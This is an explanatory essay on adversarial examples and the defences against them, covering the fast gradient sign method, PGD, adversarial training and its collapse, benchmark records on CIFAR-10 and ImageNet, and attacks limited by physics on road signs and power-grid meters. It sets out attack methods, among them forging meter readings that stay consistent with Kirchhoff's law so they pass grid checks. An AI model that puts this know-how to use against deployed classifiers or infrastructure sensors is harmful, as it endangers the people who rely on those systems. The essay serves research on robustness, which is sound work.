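# Adversarial re-training and adversarial detection, and whether they protect neural networks against physically constrained attacks

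## What adversarial examples are, and what makes an attack physically constrained

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for people to see, but models that transcribe speech, screen network traffic or monitor power-grid meters have the same weakness. Research has produced two broad kinds of defence for neural networks. Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the model's training data. Adversarial detection tries to recognise altered inputs as they arrive, so that the system can reject them or raise an alarm.

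Researchers developed both defences mainly on images and against attackers who can change any pixel by a small amount. Attackers in physical settings rarely have that freedom. A sticker on a road sign has to still fool the network when photographed, and a false meter reading has to be consistent with the readings from other meters.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour photograph, the list holds the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel. For a power grid, it might hold one reading of the current in each line. A neural network classifier computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, which training adjusts.

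Training uses a measure of error called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.577, the loss is 0.55; if it falls to 0.007, the loss rises to about 5. For each parameter, training computes how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

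An attacker can use the same calculus the other way round, holding the parameters fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the input. This gives one number per pixel value, which shows whether a slight increase there would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method. For an input x with correct label y, parameters θ and loss J, the altered input is

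x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient, plus or minus, and ε sets how far every value moves.

They demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using a photograph of a panda and an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the model labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, though people could see no difference between the two. That left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss rose from 0.55 to roughly 5 or more.

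Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, an attacker can shift the total by ε·m·n by moving every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total moves by about 10.5, although each value moves by only 0.007. Random noise of the same size barely changes the total, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. The US standards institute NIST (2025) mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not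 match human perception.

Adversarial examples can be easy to see, though. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define them by their purpose, as inputs designed to force a system into erroneous outputs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls the belief that they must be imperceptible a common misunderstanding. So a bright sticker that makes a classifier misread a sign is also an adversarial example.

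### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker it is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong label. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to label the malware harmless and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program.

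Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. White-box attackers may be rare in practice, but researchers test against them because the results show how the model performs in the worst case, and because security engineers have long assumed that the workings of a defence will eventually leak.

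*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. Against a detector, for instance, an adaptive attacker searches for an input that fools the classifier and that the detector does not flag. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since older attacks were tuned to beat older defences.

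An attacker's capabilities can be described as an attack set, which contains all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines both attacks and adversarial training in terms of this set. An attack searches the set for a version with a high loss, and adversarial training looks for parameters that keep even the highest loss in the set low. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and moves the result back into the set whenever it leaves it.

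Most work on images describes the attack set with a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Take a tiny image of three values, (120, 80, 200), and an altered version, (123, 76, 200). The change is (3, −4, 0), and the three norms in common use measure it differently:

- The infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The 2 norm is the straight-line distance, here √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The 0 norm is the number of values that changed, here 2.

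A norm-bounded attack may change every value, as long as the norm of the whole change stays within a fixed limit. An infinity-norm limit of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value independently by up to 8. A 0-norm limit instead lets the attacker change only a few values, but by as much as the scale allows, which is closer to what a sticker does.

A defended model's performance is usually reported as clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust model in a public ranking on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The robust figure is for a standard set of attacks with an infinity-norm limit of 8 out of 255. The model classified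 about 18 in every hundred pictures correctly before the attacks altered them but incorrectly afterwards. A better attack within the same limit could lower the robust accuracy, which does not directly measure performance against attacks outside that limit.

### Two kinds of physical constraint

Physics can restrict an attacker in two ways, which have little in common beyond the word.

In a physical-world attack, the attacker changes an object or a scene, and the change reaches the model only through a sensor. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign in a pattern meant to look like graffiti. Their road-sign classifier classified it as a "Speed Limit 45" sign in every picture from the laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

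A physically constrained attacker cannot set pixel values. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker cannot control the background, a printer reproduces only some colours, and the sensor may not record a very faint pattern. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes these difficulties to manufacturing the pattern and re-recording it with a sensor, two steps that a purely digital attack skips. The paper notes that most physical attacks therefore use an adversarial patch instead of faint noise over the whole image. A patch is a small, visible area whose pattern the attacker chooses freely.

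The stop sign fooled a classifier the researchers had built themselves, but complete products are harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some published attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular commercial sign-recognition system, but that success rates across the commercial systems tested were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly have a form of spatial memory, so fooling the classifier in some frames does not necessarily fool the system.

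In the other kind, the constrained measurement attack, the attacker has broken into some sensors, or into the network that carries their data. The attacker can then write false numbers directly, without a camera blurring them. But the numbers describe one physical system, and physical laws tie them together. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three meters at a junction in a power grid. All the current that passes Meter 1 divides between Meter 2 and Meter 3, so by Kirchhoff's law the first reading must equal the sum of the other two. Grid operators already run automatic checks for readings that break such rules, and a set of readings that fails the check never reaches the neural network.

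Norms fit this case badly, as an example with invented numbers shows. The true readings are 10, 6 and 4 amperes. An attacker who adds 1 to each gets 11, 7 and 5, which is a small change by any norm but fails the check because 7 and 5 make 12. An attacker who reports 20, 11 and 9 has changed one reading by 10 amperes but passes, because 11 and 9 make 20. The fast gradient sign method cannot produce a valid change here. It moves each reading up or down by the same amount ε, so the sum of Meters 2 and 3 shifts by 2ε, by −2ε or not at all, while Meter 1 shifts by ε or −ε. The two sides never match, so the forgery can pass only if ε is small enough that the mismatch falls within the check's allowance for measurement noise. NIST reports the same difficulty in network security, where attacks designed for images produce examples that could not occur.

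A physically constrained attacker also sees less. Pixels do not strictly depend on one another, and a digital attacker usually sees all of them. Li and colleagues assume an intruder who controls some of the sensors, can neither read nor alter the rest, and must finish the calculation before the next round of measurements. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues had already argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (2019) that the usual norms do not have the same significance in industrial systems. They kept a version of the 0 norm, defined as the number of channels the attacker has compromised.

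A physically constrained attack is an attack of either kind. Both kinds exclude most of the small, independent changes that a norm bound allows, but they include large changes that exceed the bound, such as a black rectangle on a red sign or a reading that has doubled along with its neighbours.

This affects what we can infer from tests on images. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and say that robustness under it does not imply robustness under more realistic ones. They are almost certain, however, that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will also fail against realistic attackers. That inference is reasonable when the realistic attacker has more freedom, but it is less safe for meters, where the physical law may rule out the small changes that fooled the model.

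### Where the question comes from

*ConAML* mainly studies attacks on neural networks that detect intruders in a simulated power grid and in data from a small water-treatment plant. Near the end, Li and colleagues briefly discuss defences, writing that adversarial re-training and adversarial detecting "are likely to mitigate ConAML attacks". They add that most earlier defences target computer vision, and they leave testing the two methods against ConAML attacks to future work.

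*ConAML* cites a survey for the two defences, *Adversarial Examples* by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), which gives rather less ground for confidence. The survey concludes that almost all defences work against only some attacks, and that safety-critical systems urgently need new defences. The "likely" in *ConAML* is therefore a conjecture without experimental support.

Adversarial training, in the strict sense, generates new adversarial examples against the current model at every training step. Adversarial re-training takes less computation because it generates a batch of examples once, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. Many papers use the two names interchangeably. Yuan and colleagues put both under the heading "Adversarial (Re)training", though the methods they describe there mostly generate new examples throughout training.

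A defence carries over if it was built for one set of attacks and also works on another, as when a network that learned to resist faint pixel noise also resists stickers. This is different from transferability, which in the literature means that an adversarial example made against one model often fools a second, even one with a different design. For example, a sticker designed against one car's classifier might also fool another car's. Black-box attackers rely on transferability when they train a substitute model of their own and attack that first.

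## How adversarial training and re-training work

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) lists a third procedure, adversarial fine-tuning, alongside adversarial re-training and adversarial training in the strict sense. The model first trains normally for some epochs (passes through the training data), then trains for some epochs on adversarial examples only, so the defender runs the attack during only part of training.

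Unlike the other two, re-training runs the attack only once, outside the training loop. The attack can therefore be slow, and the model does not have to be a neural network.

The weakness of re-training is that its examples target the original model, which the second round of training replaces. The new model may classify all of these examples correctly and still make errors elsewhere in the attack set, which a white-box attacker can find by computing new gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore renewed their examples continually during training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a related mistake in measurement. Earlier researchers had shifted a network's weights and measured its loss on adversarial examples made for the original weights, which severely underestimates the loss a new attack would cause.

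### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The attacker's change to x is δ, and S is the set of allowed changes, so adding each δ in S to x gives the attack set of x. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. E averages this loss over pairs of inputs and labels from the data distribution D, which the training set approximates. The outer minimum is over θ, so the goal is to find the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

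The defender has to choose S first. If the loss stays low enough even at its maximum over S, no perturbation in S can fool the model on that input. But this holds only for the true maximum, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that computing it for a neural network is NP-hard. Practical methods use an attack to approximate it, and many of the problems in adversarial training come from that approximation.

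### A model small enough to solve exactly

A linear model needs no approximation. Suppose a classifier takes two values, multiplies them by the weights 3 and −1, and adds the results to get a score. It labels the input positive if the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2), whose true class is positive, scores 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

An attacker who may move each value by up to 0.4 lowers the first value, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. The altered input is (0.1, 0.6), its score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the classifier misclassifies it. Each value lowers the score by 0.4 times the size of its weight, so the total fall is 0.4 × (3 + 1) = 1.6. For any linear model, the largest possible fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The fast gradient sign method produces this change because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

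A single gradient step shows how training against the attack changes the weights. The logistic loss for a positive example with score s is log(1 + e^−s), which is 0.24 on the original input and 0.85 on the altered one. With a learning rate of 1 (the factor that scales the step), one step on the altered input moves the weights from (3, −1) to about (3.06, −0.66) and raises the worst-case score from −0.3 to −0.09. A step on the original input at the same learning rate would move the weights to about (3.11, −0.96) and raise the worst-case score only to −0.26.

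The second weight shrinks because the attacker can change the second value, 0.2, by up to 0.4, which is enough to flip its sign. Whatever sign the weight has, the attacker can therefore make the second value's contribution to the score negative. The first value, 0.5, stays positive under any allowed change, so its weight can remain large. With weights (3, 0), the worst-case score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so no allowed change fools the classifier on this input. On a full dataset, adversarial training similarly makes a linear model rely less on values whose sign the attacker can flip.

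Adversarial training resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the model's score before computing the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that its effect can therefore fade once the model classifies the training examples by a wide margin, whereas the ordinary L1 penalty remains. They also found the ordinary penalty much harder to use with a neural network. On handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25, while an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the network's first layer kept its error on the training data above 5%.

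### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient with one backward pass through the neural network, and it clips any altered value that falls outside the legal range, such as a pixel above 255. It uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole distance ε, although the gradient can change along the way.

PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

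xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step length and Π, the projection, returns the result to the attack set. Under an infinity-norm limit, the projection clips each value. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel of value 120 can then range from 112 to 128. If the attack starts it at a random value of 125 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 127 and then to 129. The projection clips 129 to 128, and the pixel stays there. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the attack reverses direction, which the one-step method cannot do.

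PGD can still end on a local peak of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses, though they could not exclude isolated peaks that gradient methods miss.

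A full iteration of adversarial training with PGD goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run PGD on each image from a new random starting point.
3. Replace each image with its altered version, keeping the original label.
4. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a short way against it.
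5. Discard the altered images, so that the attack on the next batch uses the updated model.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and the altered images equal weight in step 4, while Mądry and colleagues used only the altered ones. The update in this step treats the worst change as fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst change also gives a correct direction for lowering the maximum loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. In the experiments, though, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

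The network also has to be large enough. The boundary between two classes must now separate their whole attack sets, so it may need a much more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every input the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

### Less strict objectives

Raising robust accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an extreme example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move each input by ε can always push it into a neighbouring interval and cause an error. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the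 time, with or without an attack, so it is more accurate than the first classifier when every input is attacked.

Their method, TRADES, separates the two aims:

min_θ E [ J(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_x′ J(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's label probabilities, and x′ ranges over the attack set. The first term rewards correct labels on clean inputs. The second penalises the model when its output on an altered input differs from its output on the clean one, whether or not the clean output was right. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. The inner search has to start from slightly noisy images, because the difference between the outputs is smallest at x and the gradient there is zero. The second term needs no labels, so the defender can also compute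 it on unlabelled images.

Two papers from 2026 relax the requirement further. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images close to the boundary between classes, which they identified as correctly classified images that an attack one tenth the usual size could flip. Reducing the training attack on these images to one tenth, or removing it, hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitable small attack improved clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. If the result holds beyond the small network and pictures used in this experiment, part of the usual loss of clean accuracy adds no protection.

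In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) change the goal to making the model resist small random changes to the input with high probability. Their method draws several adversarial versions of an image and weights each in proportion to e^(−c·loss), where c is a positive constant. If c is 1 and two versions have losses of 0.5 and 3, the first receives about 92% of the weight and the second 8%. Standard adversarial training would concentrate on the second. The milder goal suits chance disturbances, but a deliberate attacker looks for the rare change that works, and this method gives such changes less weight.

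### What it costs

Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps computes eight, one for each step and one for the parameter update. This matches the estimate, cited by Dyrmishi and colleagues, that it takes 8–10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues say it is typically more than ten times slower. TRADES needs the same kind of inner search, so it also takes much more computation than ordinary training.

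"Free" adversarial training, an early way to reduce the computation required, gets the gradients for both the input and the parameters from a single backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the change to the input can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the fast gradient sign method. An epoch of training with it takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, because it needs one gradient for the attack and another for the update.

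They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to a robust accuracy of 45% in 6 minutes. Earlier work had reported taking 10 hours to reach that level with free training and 80 hours with PGD. Most of the difference comes from a faster training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up PGD. When both methods used these improvements, PGD training took 69 minutes and one-step training about 12, so the one-step attack itself makes training five or six times faster. PGD gave the more robust model.

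Some attacks, such as those that rewrite a working program, cannot use gradients so directly, and each example can take far more work to produce. This makes re-training look more attractive, since it needs only one batch of examples.

### Sudden collapse in one-step training

Early experiments suggested that the one-step method does not always find the worst change to an input. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 17.9% of the one-step examples computed from its own gradients, but 19.6% of those computed from an undefended network. If the method always found the worst change, changes of the same size computed from the undefended network could not have caused more errors.

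The problem can become much worse within a single epoch. In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, a network trained with a one-step attack reached 40.1% accuracy against PGD and 43.5% against the one-step attack. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell to 0.0% against PGD and jumped to 86.7% against the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues had already named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A defender who tested with only the one-step attack would see only a sudden improvement.

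Training can meet its objective, a low loss at the point where the single step lands, in two ways. It can make the model robust throughout the attack set, or it can bend the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless point while damaging points remain elsewhere in the set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. In a tiny network with four filters, they traced the failure to one filter that had become an edge detector and strongly amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

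Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show the bending in another way in *SORA*. They took a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255 and varied the size of the one-step attack. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, so the smaller change did more harm. The network had fitted particular step sizes, which they call epsilon overfitting.

Wong and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting the single step from a random point in the attack set. They suggested that this made the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing every PGD example to a corner of the attack set, where each value has moved by the full limit, and the resulting models were as robust as before. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, so the gradient stays accurate over that distance. They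 matched the robustness of the random start without any randomness by reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes success to recovering from each collapse. In its experiment, one-step training without random starts stayed robust when a few batches of PGD training followed every collapse.

The random start only partly solves the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it raised the largest limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Their own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random neighbour point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at every limit they tried, but made one-step training about three times slower. Since one-step training already takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, this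 removes most of the saving over PGD.

SORA aims to give the same protection without the extra computation. Training already computes one gradient to build the adversarial example and another to update the parameters on that example. Teymourian and colleagues extend the second calculation back to the input and compare the directions of the two input gradients. In one run, the directions began to agree less at batch 3775, about 50 batches before the one-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The method uses this comparison to set the largest allowed step for the next batch, then draws a random step below that maximum for each input value. They report that SORA consistently prevented collapse across datasets and network designs with the same settings. Earlier remedies often needed separate tuning for each case, which used up some of the time saved by one-step training.

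### Slow decline in long training

PGD training can fail more gradually. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on test images. This accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with perturbations limited to 4/255.

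When training continues for a long time, adversarially trained networks can become robust around the training images without becoming robust around new ones. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. In the weight-perturbation paper, one such network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images after 200 epochs, but on only 43% of the test images. Ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on test data during long training, or at least do not get worse.

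The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. Rice and colleagues found that this raised the robust accuracy of plain PGD training to the level reported for TRADES, and that the robust accuracy of TRADES fell when training continued. Some of the apparent progress from newer objectives may therefore have come from when researchers stopped training. Using the test images to choose when to stop slightly inflates the result, so a fair procedure needs separate validation images.

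Weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the inputs. After building the adversarial images, the method finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on the whole batch. It computes the training gradient at the changed weights, updates them and then removes the change. This favours flat regions, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and such regions tend to go with a smaller gap between training and test robustness. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the method raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.4% and the last-epoch robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%, with about 8% more training time. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) notes that the method reduces robust overfitting but does not eliminate it.

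Another response is to give the network more images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) generated them with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The generator for CIFAR-10 was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so no new photographs were needed. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used the same generated images for defences that come with a mathematical guarantee, and describes how they were mixed with the original data. Each epoch drew 30% of its images from the original data and 70% from a pool of between one and ten million generated ones. With so many different pictures, the network has less opportunity to memorise the surroundings of each. The generated images make the training pictures more varied but leave the set of attacks unchanged.

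Researchers disagree about how closely the slow decline and the sudden collapse are related. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the collapse but robustness still fell slightly in longer training, and concluded that the two problems need separate treatment. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that in both, as in ordinary overfitting, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. Both views can be right, since the two problems could share this tendency and still need different remedies.

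### The attack set becomes part of the model

Each of these methods improves the search for damaging changes, the weight given to them, or how well the network generalizes to new images. They all keep the set of attacks that the defender chose at the start. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to resist changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit.

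The attack set can also differ in shape. Suppose the small linear model's two inputs are meter readings that a physical law forces to rise or fall by the same amount, and that an attacker can shift both by up to 2. The model with weights (3, 0), which withstood every independent change of 0.4, scores 1.5 on the true readings and −4.5 when both are lowered by 2. The same attack lowers the score of the undefended model, which has weights (3, −1), only to −2.7, so the earlier training has made the model more sensitive to this attack.

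Training against the joint shift would push the two weights towards equal size and opposite sign, for example (3, −3). With these weights, a joint shift of any size cancels out and the score stays at 0.9. But independent changes of 0.4 lower the score by 2.4, to −1.5, and cause a misclassification. Each defence works against the changes that the inner maximisation searched during its training, but not against those used to train the other.

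## How much robustness adversarial training gives on images

An adversarially trained network still makes mistakes under the kinds of attack its defender chose for training. On CIFAR-10, with an infinity-norm limit of 8/255, the best network classifies about 74% of test images correctly under attack. The record was 44% in 2017, and most of the improvement came before 2021.

### How researchers measure robustness

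Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A weak attack can miss image changes that would cause a misclassification, which makes the defence's score too high.

Wang and colleagues tested the same small CIFAR-10 networks, trained with PGD, against several attacks. Accuracy was 51.8% against ten PGD steps, 50.3% against a hundred, and 46.7% against AutoAttack, the usual test. They also tested MART, a training method that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. MART scored 1.8 points higher than plain adversarial training against ten PGD steps, but the two methods were nearly equal against AutoAttack, at 46.70% and 46.74%.

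AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step length. One uses the usual loss and the other the difference-of-logits ratio, which still works on extremely confident networks.

Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 10 and the next two labels 7 and 4, then converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the network's answer, but it brings the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD stops changing the image. The ratio divides the correct label's lead over the second label by its lead over the third. It equals (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 0.5 with or without the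 multiplication, so its gradient remains usable. The attack succeeds when it pushes the ratio below zero.

Of the other two attacks, Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign the image to another class. Square Attack alters randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the alterations that help. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence makes them useless.

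RobustBench is a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes models that classify with random steps or run an optimisation procedure on each input. Such models can defeat a standard attack without being any more robust, and only an attack adapted to the model would reveal this. Its organisers regard adaptive attacks as valuable but too slow to standardise, so they restrict the models instead.

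AutoAttack sometimes overestimates the robustness of models admitted to the ranking too, so the ranking also lists each model's lowest known robust accuracy. One defence scored 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% when testers ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks with more restarts. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused adversarial examples made against the network it was built on.

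Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model has the same weakness. The model uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal values of an adversarially trained network. The original network scores 73.71%. An attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the added operation lowers the MeanSparse score to 73.10%, turning the apparent gain of 1.6 points into a small loss. Adding MeanSparse to an earlier record-holding model raised its score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%.

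AutoAttack seems more reliable for networks that rely on adversarial training alone. Scionis and colleagues built larger sets of gradient attacks and tested them on 13 defences that they had not used to design the sets. Under the infinity norm, their strongest set was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under the 2 norm, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did.

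### The records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench has also tested older networks with AutoAttack, so their scores are comparable. The table follows the CIFAR-10 record from Mądry and colleagues' network to the present leader. It includes *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020); *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used generated images; *Robust Principles* (2023), which changed the network's design; and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues.

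| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | *Robust Principles* | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

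Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 8 points between 2020 and 2024. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network first. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison puts the MeanSparse version of the same network first, using its AutoAttack score even though the adapted attack had already reduced its robust accuracy below that figure.

Extra training images account for much of the progress. In *Uncovering the Limits*, the same network design reached 65.87% robust accuracy with additional images and 57.14% without them. The networks from 2023 used 50 million generated images, and the leading network used 300 million.

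Accuracy is lower when a model must distinguish more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the leading model on RobustBench in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

Researchers usually test ImageNet models with a limit of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In Bunzel's comparison, robust ImageNet models had 26% to 64% robust accuracy and 50% to 84% clean accuracy, while an undefended reference model had 93.58% clean accuracy. A large network with MeanSparse reached 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure may be too high, because the adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

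### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more images would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, more than 200 combinations in all. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For training images of perfect quality, the formula is

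L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. It is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another, which means that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

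Robust accuracy approaches that level very slowly. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The fits also showed that the previous record network was too large for its dataset. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

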